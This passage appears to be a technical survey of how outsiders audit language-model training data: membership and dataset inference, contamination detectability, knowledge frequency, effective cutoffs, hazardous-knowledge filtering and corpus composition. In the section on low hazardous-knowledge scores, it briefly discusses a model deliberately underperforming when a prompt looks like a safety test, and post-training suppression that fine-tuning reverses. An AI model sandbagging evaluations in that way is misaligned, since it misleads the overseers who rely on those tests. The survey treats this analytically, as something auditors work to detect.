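Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran this attack on a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on subsets of the web dataset C4. For models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number barely helped. An outsider could not run the attack on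 a released model, because it requires text from the same distribution as the secret corpus and enough money to retrain the model many times. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what cheaper attacks could achieve in this setting.

Repetition makes training data easier to detect. With the total amount of training held constant, detection had an AUC of 0.744 for a small model trained twice on half the data, against 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. For another model, the AUC was 0.797 after ten passes. A benchmark that many websites have copied, or that a developer used repeatedly in fine-tuning, may therefore be easier to detect than an ordinary web page.

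Decisions about single texts are less reliable than the averages suggest. Many depend so heavily on chance events in training, such as the order of the data, that Hayes and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically from a coin flip. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 287 were not, in a pool where half of the texts were. If only one in ten texts in the pool had been training data, about 22% of those above the same cut-off would have been.

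Carlini and colleagues argue against judging attacks by their average accuracy. They recommend measuring how many training texts an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one unseen text in 1,000. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard, which is more relevant than average accuracy if the result is to support an accusation.

### Dataset inference

A benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of items, so an auditor can pool many weak signals. Suppose that training shifts the average score of a text by a tenth of a standard deviation. For single texts this gives an AUC of about 0.53, which is nearly useless. With n suspect texts and n reference texts, however, the difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is:

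z = 0.1 × √(n/2)

With 1,000 texts on each side, z is 2.24, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 80 tries.

Maini and colleagues built dataset inference on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Collect a suspect set and a reference set that the model has never seen. Divide each into two parts, A and B.
2. Run many membership tests on every text in part A. Maini and colleagues used 52 overlapping ones, including loss, Min-K%, the zlib ratio and the change in probability when someone adds typos to the text.
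3. Fit a linear model that learns which of these scores best separate the suspect texts from the reference texts. The useful scores differ from one kind of text to another.
4. Apply the linear model to part B and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data. A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection.

On Pythia 12B, this correctly identified the training text in all 20 subsets of the Pile, with p-values of 0.01 or less. When Maini and colleagues compared two sets of unseen text, every p-value was at least 0.58, so there were no false alarms. The way they combined results helped. They repeated the test on ten random divisions of the data and merged the p-values with:

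p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999, so the combined value is small only if all ten are very small. How the data was prepared also mattered. Maini and colleagues tried six ways of handling outliers and scaling the scores, and three produced at least one false alarm.

The method assumes that the auditor can read the model's loss, that the reference set has stayed private, and that both sets come from the same distribution. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Pooling magnifies any difference between the sets, whether or not training caused it. If the reference texts are a tenth of a standard deviation harder to predict for some other reason, the p-value will be as small as if training had caused that gap. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts as the reference set, but the published version has usually been edited,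 and editing alone could make the two sets differ. For a benchmark, the nearest equivalent is a set of questions that its creators wrote at the same time and never released.

### Making an artificial reference set

Few benchmarks have such a set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating one:

1. Cut the suspect documents into short snippets and divide the snippets into two pools.
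2. Train a small language model, the generator, on the first pool so that it learns the style.
3. Split each snippet in the second pool into a beginning and an ending. Give the generator the beginning and have it write a new ending.
4. Use the real endings as the suspect set and the generated ones as the reference set. The audited model may have trained on the real endings, but it can't have trained on the new ones.
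5. Train one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another using the text plus the audited model's membership scores.
6. Test whether the second classifier does significantly better than the first.

The first classifier is a blind baseline built into the method. Both classifiers can detect slightly clumsy generated endings, but in principle only the second can detect signs of training. This works only if the generator writes well enough that adding membership scores can still improve classification. In the original experiments, the t-test alone used 1,000 suspect texts and 1,000 generated ones, in addition to the text for training the generator and the classifiers, and many benchmarks are smaller than that.

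### How three methods do on real benchmarks

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested dataset inference, its synthetic variant and CoDeC on 25 models. CoDeC measures whether an extra item from the same dataset helps or hurts a model's predictions. In the 335 cases where the true answer was known, the methods were right 201 times, or 60%. The table shows the total number of correct outcomes in each setting.

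| Models and data | Dataset inference | Synthetic variant | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, subsets of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, benchmark training and test splits | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, medical exam questions | 18 of 28 | – | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, post-training data | 47 of 66 | – | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

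Dataset inference did best overall, mostly because it worked on the Pile, where the reference text was a random sample. Even there, it missed the Common Crawl subset in all four Pythia models. On OLMo 2, it was affected by distribution shift. The developers had trained OLMo 2 on the training split of GSM8K but, according to Zarzecki and colleagues, not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. With each benchmark's test split as the reference set, dataset inference flagged all three training splits in every model. A benchmark's two splits can differ in difficulty or in how people wrote them, and that seems to have been enough to cause the false positives. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases, more often than dataset inference was.

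Some of those false alarms may have been correct. Shi and colleagues list FLAN, an instruction dataset built from many public datasets, among OLMo 2's mid-training sources. If FLAN includes DROP's training questions, the method was right to flag them. Either way, the method's three correct detections on GSM8K are less impressive, because it would have flagged any training split in this experiment.

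The method also missed a lot of data that models had been trained on. It failed to detect the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the medical models. In the Polish models, it missed the fine-tuning examples and flagged preference data in base models that had never been trained on it.

The synthetic variant failed on the Pile because its generator was trained on too little data. With 2,000 documents per subset, the text-only classifier distinguished real endings from generated ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the membership scores added almost nothing. Zarzecki and colleagues then switched to reference sets from a generator trained on nearly the whole of each subset. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct outcomes rose from 12 to 23 of 32. All nine remaining errors were misses. The method's 13 correct outcomes on OLMo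 2 make it look better than it is, since in 12 of them the right answer was "not trained".

CoDeC flagged every subset of the Pile, whether or not Pythia had trained on that half. This is less of a failure than the score implies, because CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text rather than with particular items, and because the count treats "uncertain" verdicts as wrong. Still, a model trained only on a benchmark's training split would get much the same CoDeC score as one trained on the test split.

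Zarzecki and colleagues also ran dataset inference and CoDeC on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta with undisclosed training data. Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on the GSM8K training split, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. They infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on that split. All the models received the same questions, so a difference between the two splits is unlikely to explain Gemma 3's different results. But dataset inference missed known exposure so often that the lack of a flag would be weak evidence on its own.

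### How much exposure a test can miss

A negative result may mean that the model never saw the benchmark or that the test had too little power to tell. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how large the exposed share of a benchmark must be before a test is likely to notice it. Their calculation starts from a detector's efficacy, e:

e = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items

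If a share α of the items is exposed, the average over the whole benchmark moves by α × e standard deviations. The random error in an average over m items is 1/√m standard deviations, so exposure moves the result by α × e × √m standard errors. A test with a 5% false positive rate needs a shift of 1.645 standard errors to reach its threshold half the time, and another 0.841 to reach it 80% of the time. The smallest share it can reliably detect is therefore about:

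α = 2.486 / (e × √m)

Applied to benchmarks of different sizes, the formula gives these shares:

| Efficacy | 30 items (AIME) | 500 items (MATH-500) | 1,319 items (GSM8K test) | 14,000 items (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Impossible | 37% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.66 | 69% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 11% | 7% | 2% |

If scores follow a bell curve, an efficacy of 0.3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.58, and an efficacy of 0.66 to an AUC of 0.68, the best average in OLMo-Detect. With an efficacy of 0.3, a developer who had trained on 150 of the GSM8K test questions would still go undetected about two times in three. For a 30-question test, the formula gives an impossible 151%. Even if the model had seen every question, the detector would miss it about half the time.

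These figures assume that the auditor already knows the average score on unseen items. Estimating that average from a reference set of n items adds error, so m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 250 reference questions, the smallest detectable share of GSM8K at an efficacy of 0.3 rises from 23% to 57%.

The formula is also too optimistic for small samples. Shihab and colleagues trained small models on half of a collection of texts and used the formula to calculate how many items an audit would need for 80% power when a fifth of the items were exposed. In the nine experiments that passed their checks for distribution shift and similar problems, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, but the actual power at those sizes was between 1% and 74%. Audits typically needed about 1.7 times as many items as the formula gave. The researchers suspect that the bell-curve approximation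 breaks down at these sizes, but they did not isolate the cause. Simulating the actual test on known seen and unseen items gave much safer estimates, with power between 79% and 92%, and in one experiment the simulation correctly gave no recommendation.

How well a contamination test works depends on the form in which the model saw the questions. Shihab and colleagues inserted questions from SQuAD, a reading test, four times each into the training data of a small Pythia model. Compared with a clean run, exact copies shifted the scores of the exposed items by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and questions with their words shuffled by 0.44. Training on the answers alone produced no detectable shift. So a test that is good at detecting verbatim copies may detect other kinds of exposure poorly or not at all.

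Measuring efficacy requires items that the model has definitely seen, and an outsider has no such items for a closed corpus. At best, an outsider can try a range of plausible values for efficacy, as in the table, and report which levels of exposure the test could have missed.

### Reinforcement learning and reworded data

Reinforcement learning can hide contamination from earlier training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on benchmark questions, which inflated their scores, and then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The AUC fell for every detector on every benchmark tested. They reject the explanation that the models forgot the questions.

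The longest run had 156 steps, far fewer than some leading open reasoning models receive, and detection got worse as training went on. Wang and colleagues expect that much longer training would make all existing detectors no better than guessing. This is an extrapolation, but it is a reason for caution about reassuring results from small, lightly post-trained models, such as those of Lau and colleagues. An auditor of a reasoning model should run the test on the base model if the developer has released it.

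A developer could also disguise the data on purpose. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, imagine a dispute in which a prosecutor presents a membership test, the accused developer may have reworded the text before training, and the judge can't inspect the training data. They found that membership tests work less well on models trained on reworded text, and concluded that these tests are not sufficient evidence on their own. They did not test CoDeC, which may be harder to evade this way.

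### Whether membership inference can prove training

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes a more basic objection. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To convince a judge that a developer used a text, an accuser has to show that the test rarely accuses developers who didn't.
2. That false positive rate is the chance that the test would flag this text in a model trained without it.
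3. Measuring the rate directly would mean retraining the model without the text, which the accuser can't do.
4. Measuring it on other unseen texts works only if they resemble the suspect text in every respect that affects the score, and the accuser usually can't show that they do.
5. The false positive rate is therefore unknown, and the test proves nothing.

The blind baselines strongly support the fourth step, because researchers who tried hard to match their texts still left differences that a word count could find. A blind classifier that scores 0.5 is some evidence that the texts match, but a better classifier might find a subtler difference.

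An accused developer has a defence even when the reference set is well matched. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Rezaei and Liu show that attacks often flag unseen texts that closely resemble a training text. A developer could demonstrate this in court by running the accuser's test on similar texts that the model wasn't trained on. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these attacks can identify a group of similar texts that a model has memorized, but can't reliably determine which of them it trained on. With a benchmark, the developer could say that the model had trained only on the training split, or on another website's version of the same problems.

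One possible reply is to control the errors statistically. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer to existing attacks that limits the expected proportion of flagged texts that were not in the training data. This would help an auditor who has to make thousands of decisions at once. It's hard to see how it answers the objection, though, because any such guarantee requires some way of knowing how unseen texts would score, which an outsider lacks.

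A better approach is to test different models on the same texts, as Ni and colleagues did when they flagged far more medical questions for the Qwen family than for others. Differences in age or style between two groups of texts can't explain that result. This removes the most common source of error, but it doesn't give an exact false positive rate, because the models still differ in size, ability and the languages they handle well.

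The strength of evidence needed also depends on how the result will be used. A court may need something close to proof, while someone choosing a model needs only a reasonable estimate. That person could use error rates measured on open-data models to update a probability with Bayes' theorem, but those rates vary widely. Dataset inference raised no false alarms on the Pile but flagged six of the 15 supposedly unseen splits in the OLMo 2 experiment. In the earlier worked example, that 40% rate left exposure less likely than not even after a positive result.

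The paper allows three exceptions to its argument. Two require the data's owner to have planted random or watermarked text before the model was trained, which gives the test a known false positive rate. The third is extraction, in which the model reproduces the text itself. A long, unpredictable passage has almost no chance of appearing by luck, so the accuser doesn't need to estimate an error rate from other texts. Qwen2.5's word-for-word completions of MATH-500 problems are evidence of this kind. They show that the training data contained those problems or something very close to them, but not which file the problems came from or whether anyone included them on purpose.

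## What knowledge tests show about the subjects a corpus covers

A knowledge test gives a rough indication of how much a corpus contained about a subject, such as medicine, because models are more likely to know facts that appeared often in their training data. Contamination tests don't show this, because they are designed to detect particular questions in the data. A knowledge test score also depends on the model's size, the question format and the developer's post-training.

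### Frequency and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how open-data models' accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in the training corpus. They counted a document as relevant if it mentions both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. This measure is crude, because when they read one such document for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

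Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model to test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from the web dataset C4 (about 30% of it), and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which shows that frequency in the corpus does affect what a model knows. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, since the model trained on all of C4 already got most of them wrong.

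Estimating how often a fact appears in a corpus from a model's score is less reliable than predicting the score from the frequency. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, although both had trained on the same corpus. A low score could therefore come from a small model or from a corpus with little on the subject. A high score doesn't require many mentions either. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the star and the constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data.

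Corpora also resemble one another. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how many relevant documents they had in each of four large web-based corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.94 to 0.97. Most of the variation in what a model knows thus reflects what people write about online, which an outsider could guess without testing the model.

Because of this similarity, an outsider can count mentions in an open corpus, plot a closed-data model's accuracy against those counts, and look for subjects where the model falls well below its own curve. Because this compares the model with itself, its size matters less. The approach is riskier for a recent corpus with a lot of synthetic text, since the four corpora all date from 2022 or earlier.

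### Estimating frequencies from internal representations

Anyone with the weights can look inside the model as well as at its answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Take the phrase "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should continue with "trumpet". Let s be the representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the final representation from which the model predicts the next word. The calculation that leads from s to o is complicated, but for some kinds of fact a simple formula comes close:

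o ≈ W s + b

Here W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers. The same W and b work for other musicians and their instruments. Merullo and colleagues found that such a formula works well for facts that appeared often in training. In OLMo 7B, it worked almost perfectly for kinds of fact whose subject and answer appeared together at least 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older open-data model, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B.

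They used this pattern to estimate how often a term appeared in a corpus:

1. Choose a kind of fact, such as musicians and their instruments. For eight examples, measure how small changes in s affect o, and average the results to get W and b.
2. Measure how often the formula predicts the same word as the model. Also measure how often one can use the formula to edit s so that the model switches to a different answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.
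3. Do this for many kinds of fact in an open-data model, count the real frequencies in its corpus, and train a statistical model to predict the frequencies from these measurements.
4. Take the same measurements in another model, apply the statistical model, and adjust for the size of the other model's corpus.

The last step needs the size of the corpus, which is one of the few things that most open-weight developers disclose.

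To test the method, Merullo and colleagues trained the statistical model on OLMo 7B and applied it to GPT-J, then did the reverse. Both times, they tested it on kinds of fact that the statistical model hadn't been trained on. The table shows how often the estimated frequency of an answer, such as "trumpet", was within a factor of ten of the true frequency.

| Basis of the estimate | From OLMo to GPT-J (%) | From GPT-J to OLMo (%) |
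|---|---|---|
| Internal representations | 65 | 49 |
| Accuracy and log-probabilities | 42 | 41 |
| Always guessing the average | 31 | 41 |

The representations clearly contain information about frequency that the model's answers don't, at least in the first direction. In the second, the improvement over guessing the average is small compared with the variation between runs. The method's estimates of how often a subject and an answer appeared together, which is closer to what one wants to know about a fact, were little better than guesses.

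Individual estimates can be far off. The method estimated 3.0 million mentions of Australia in GPT-J's corpus, fairly close to the true count of 3.6 million, but it estimated 975,000 mentions of the constellation Boötes when there were 2,817. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times in the corpus. The method estimated 5,826 mentions of her when Merullo and colleagues used Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry.

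Nobody has checked the method on a model with undisclosed training data, and only the developer could. OLMo and GPT-J are both base models trained mostly on English text, so the results may not hold for a multilingual model or one with heavy post-training. An auditor can repeat the estimate with several subjects, as in the Diana example, and distrust it if the results disagree. With errors of this size, the method might show whether a corpus mentioned a term thousands or millions of times, but it couldn't detect that a developer had halved the amount of medical text.

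### Effective cutoffs

Developers usually give one cutoff date for a whole model, but a corpus may contain news up to one year and an encyclopedia from another. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore estimate an effective cutoff for each source, meaning the date of the version that the model knows best. For Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the start of every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a low value means that the model finds the text predictable. They dropped the most extreme 2.5% of values at each end, averaged the rest for each month, and rescaled the averages so that they run from 0 to 1:

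relative perplexity in month m = (P(m) − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

The month with a relative perplexity of 0 is the effective cutoff. Comparing versions of the same articles largely avoids distribution shift, since their subject and style barely change from month to month.

| Model | Wikipedia snapshot in the corpus | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | March 2020 | March 2020 |
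| RedPajama 7B | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's developers included a snapshot from 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia text in the corpus was older and came from web crawls. A new crawl contains many old copies of Wikipedia articles from other websites, and the filters meant to remove duplicates often miss them. In FalconRW's corpus, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. Pythia's cutoff matches its snapshot because the developers of its corpus deliberately included it three times. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier and less distinct cutoff.

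FalconRW learned Wikipedia's content even though its developers had excluded all of wikipedia.org. A publisher therefore can't conclude that a developer crawled its website just because a model can answer questions about its articles.

The method works on models of different sizes and needs only about 100 articles. Cheng and colleagues also tried it on three open-weight models with undisclosed training data. They estimated that Gemma's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was around 2021 and that those of Llama 2 and Mistral were much earlier, but left these results out of their main findings because they couldn't verify them.

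An effective cutoff is the date that best matches a model's knowledge, which may be years before its newest training text. RedPajama's corpus includes text from 2023, so it could contain a problem published in 2021 even though the model's effective cutoff is in 2019. Someone choosing recent problems for a contamination test needs the date of the newest text, which a minimum in perplexity doesn't provide.

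Tests on dated events are better suited to finding that later date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the point at which a model's answers about events suddenly get worse. xAI's Grok 4 answered well about events from the beginning of 2021 to late 2024, but scored lower and refused far more often on later ones. *LLMLagBench* therefore puts the earliest probable end of Grok 4's training data at late 2024. The refusals make this estimate less certain, because developers often train assistants to decline questions about events after the official cutoff. A model trained this way could have seen later text without showing it.

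### Knowledge of particular people and organisations

In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) test whether a model's training data included anything about a particular person, in any document, which they call entity-level membership inference. Their method needs only the model's text output. They give the model a name and a list of clues, such as related people and places, and ask who the person is. They repeat the question with the clues reordered, some clues removed or more randomness in the output, and measure how similar the replies are. If the training data covered the person, the replies should give the same facts. A classifier trained on known cases then predicts whether the person was in the training data.

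On OpenLLaMA 7B, an open-data model, the best version classified 93% of people correctly. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen people, another version identified 72.5% of the seen ones. For organisations, no version identified more than 26.5% of the seen ones at that threshold. Zhu and Yang also tested Qwen2.5-72B, whose data is closed, and got an AUC of 0.938.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. For the people in the training data, all 20 clues came from the person's own Wikipedia page. For the unseen people, Zhu and Yang invented names by joining halves of two real ones, and took every clue from a different random page. The consistency of a model's replies could therefore depend on whether the clues fit together rather than on whether the person was in the training data. Qwen's output described some of the lists as looking like "a random assortment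 of names and dates". The method also worked better with more clues. Zhu and Yang take this as a sign that clues bring out memorized information, but more clues also make it easier to tell a coherent list from a random one.

A fairer test would use real people who became known only after the model was trained, and give clues that are all true of the same person. Until someone runs that test, a positive result for a private individual is weak evidence that the training data covered them, especially if the prompt included detailed clues.

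### Low scores on hazardous knowledge

Some developers remove text about dangerous subjects from the corpus so that the model never learns it. An outsider may suspect such filtering if a model does badly on a test of that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of how filtering affects scores, because it compares otherwise similar models trained with and without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents containing at least two terms from a long list of specialist biological vocabulary, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a shorter final stage, a strong filter used the same rule, while a weak filter kept the flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless.

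O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of biological knowledge related to weapons risks. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, and three other models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the answer options. The researchers therefore also scored the models on the other 868 questions. In another version of the test, they didn't show the models the options and compared the probability each model gave to each answer.

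| Test | Unfiltered (%) | Strong filter (%) | Weak filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

Filtering lowered the score on the hazardous subject and barely affected general knowledge. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They scored 40% on the full benchmark, and someone who saw only that score might have concluded that they still knew a fair amount.

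An outsider could learn very little from the same scores without the unfiltered model for comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% on the 868 questions, 21 points more than the unfiltered model. That gap is more than twice the effect of filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute it to Llama's much larger training set and better tuning. They list Google among the developers that have mentioned filtering harmful content, but its Gemma 3 4B scored 52.4%, also well above the unfiltered model. An outsider who ranked these models by score and assumed the lowest ones were filtered would have mislabeled the unfiltered model.

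### Other explanations of a low score

Several other things can produce a low score, and each has its own signs.

| Explanation | Observation that favours it over filtering |
|---|---|
| The model is small or weak | It does equally badly on specialist questions in other fields |
| The model refuses to answer | Its token probabilities, or those of the base model, favour the right answers |
| The developer suppressed the knowledge in post-training | The score recovers after fine-tuning on unrelated text |
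| The model underperforms deliberately | The score is well below chance, or rises when the prompt no longer looks like a safety test |
| The test is badly posed | The score changes a lot with the format, or capable unfiltered models also do badly |

The test with hidden options avoids most refusals because it compares probabilities instead of requiring the model to write an answer. Post-training can change these probabilities too, so the base model is again the better one to test.

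O'Brien and colleagues tested suppression by applying circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject, to the unfiltered model. In ordinary tests, this lowered scores about as much as filtering did. They then fine-tuned the suppressed and filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Even extensive fine-tuning on text about the subject restored far less knowledge in the filtered models than in the suppressed ones.

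The two kinds of model also differed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models could use the passage to answer correctly, but the circuit-broken ones mostly couldn't. This check takes less compute than fine-tuning and needs no access to the weights. Both checks come from experiments with one size of model and one family of suppression methods, so they might not distinguish a filtered model from one suppressed by a more thorough method.

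Deliberate underperformance is the hardest to rule out. A model that can identify the right answers and avoids them can score below 25%, whereas a model without the knowledge should score close to 25%. On 868 questions, luck alone would rarely produce a score below about 22%. But a capable model could deliberately score about 25%, making its result indistinguishable from that of a model without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities. Rapid recovery would therefore be evidence against filtering, though it wouldn't show whether the model or its developer had hidden the knowledge.

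A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology text. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models' scores rose by two points and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

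A sixth possible explanation is that the corpus contains little about the subject because the developer never collected the specialist papers that discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on more scientific text than usual, partly to make sure that the unfiltered one would learn the subject. Low scores across all of biology would suggest a general shortage of scientific text, while low scores only in hazardous biology would suggest a filter. But the filter O'Brien and colleagues used also removed many harmless biology documents, which would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

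### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

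The halving alone would be almost invisible in a test. In Kandpal and colleagues' results for the largest BLOOM model, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. Halving the number of documents would then cost about 3 points:

10 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3

This is only a rough guide, since it applies a trend seen in an older model's answers to trivia questions to specialist biology. But most of the explanations in the table could easily account for a difference of that size.

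Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, although it had worked in *Deep Ignorance*. They suggest that the details of the filter matter, but they can't make a precise comparison because developers often don't state in model cards how much data they removed. An outsider therefore can't conclude from a model's high score on a test of hazardous knowledge that its developer left the corpus unfiltered.

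How much a filter changes a model also depends on what it removes. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific or technical field can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. Removing toxic text, or text on a very narrow scientific topic, has not had the same lasting effect. The developer of a model that readily produces insults may therefore still have removed most insults from its training corpus.

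## Estimating the mix of sources in a corpus

A low score on biology can hint at a gap in a corpus, but publishers and rival researchers usually want to know its whole composition, such as how much of it was code, books or French. Outsiders have tried to estimate this from benchmark scores, text that a model writes freely, and the files that developers release with the weights. Some of these methods give proportions, while others give only examples or show that a source was present.

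| Evidence | What it gives | Text it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of benchmark scores | Relative strengths, no proportions | All stages of training together |
| Freely generated text | Proportions | Mainly the pretraining corpus |
| Order of merges in the tokenizer | Proportions | The tokenizer's own training text |
| Odd tokens in the vocabulary | Presence of a source, sometimes a rough frequency | The tokenizer's training text |
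| Odd tokens that the model can translate | Presence of a phrase | Any stage of training |
| Difference between base and fine-tuned weights | Substitute examples | Fine-tuning data |
| Text generated after a chat marker | Examples, some of them near-copies | Post-training data |

### Score profiles

If a model beats others of its size at programming but trails them in history, its corpus probably contained relatively more code and less history than theirs. Estimating the percentages is much harder, because a score depends on the amount and quality of the code as well as its share. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens that is 10% code contains 1.5 trillion tokens of code, while one of 2 trillion tokens that is 40% code contains only 0.8 trillion. The model with the smaller share of code could easily be better at programming, and post-training on coding tasks could widen its lead. Language shares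 are similarly hard to estimate from scores in different languages, because models can transfer knowledge between languages. For example, training Llama 3 on Spanish test questions raised its English score.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how well such design choices predict benchmark scores. They collected 92 base models and recorded each one's size, amount of training text, architecture and, where the developer had published it, the percentage of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing. They also measured features of text that the models generated. For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained a statistical model to predict scores and tested it on language models it had not been trained on. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks.

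| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Using only size and amount of text | Using all useful features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

On most benchmarks, the predictions depended mainly on model size and the amount of training text. Adding the other features cut the remaining error by 3% to 28%. Those figures are probably slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues chose the features that reduced the error on these same models. Even with all this information, the predicted programming score was off by seven points on average. An outsider has to work backwards from the score to an unknown share of code, and will do worse.

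The study found that models trained on more than about 20–25% code tended to do better at programming and worse on tests of everyday language, and that 15–25% seemed to be a good compromise. The researchers mostly confirmed this by training small models on different mixes. A model that is strong at programming and oddly weak at language for its size may therefore have been trained on a lot of code. But the data covers mostly English base models released up to 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

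### Letting the model write freely

A base model learns to imitate its corpus, so the text it writes without a prompt should resemble a random sample of that corpus. Liu and colleagues gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text and generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts. GPT-4o mini then sorted them by type of source. On a sample of real training documents, a human reader agreed with its sorting 86% of the time.

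For models trained on three open corpora, the correlation between a source's share of the generated text and its true share of the corpus was 0.92 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic writing, 0.68 for code and only 0.37 for books. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only three true mixes to match. A high correlation for web text means that models trained on more of it tend to generate more of it, but the generated percentages can still differ from the true ones.

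Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimated the percentages themselves:

1. Choose the categories and train a small classifier on 5,000 known documents from each.
2. Use other known documents to measure how often the classifier mistakes one category for another.
3. Generate texts from the target model with neutral prompts, and average the classifier's verdicts.
4. Find the mix of categories that would produce this average, given the classifier's usual mistakes.

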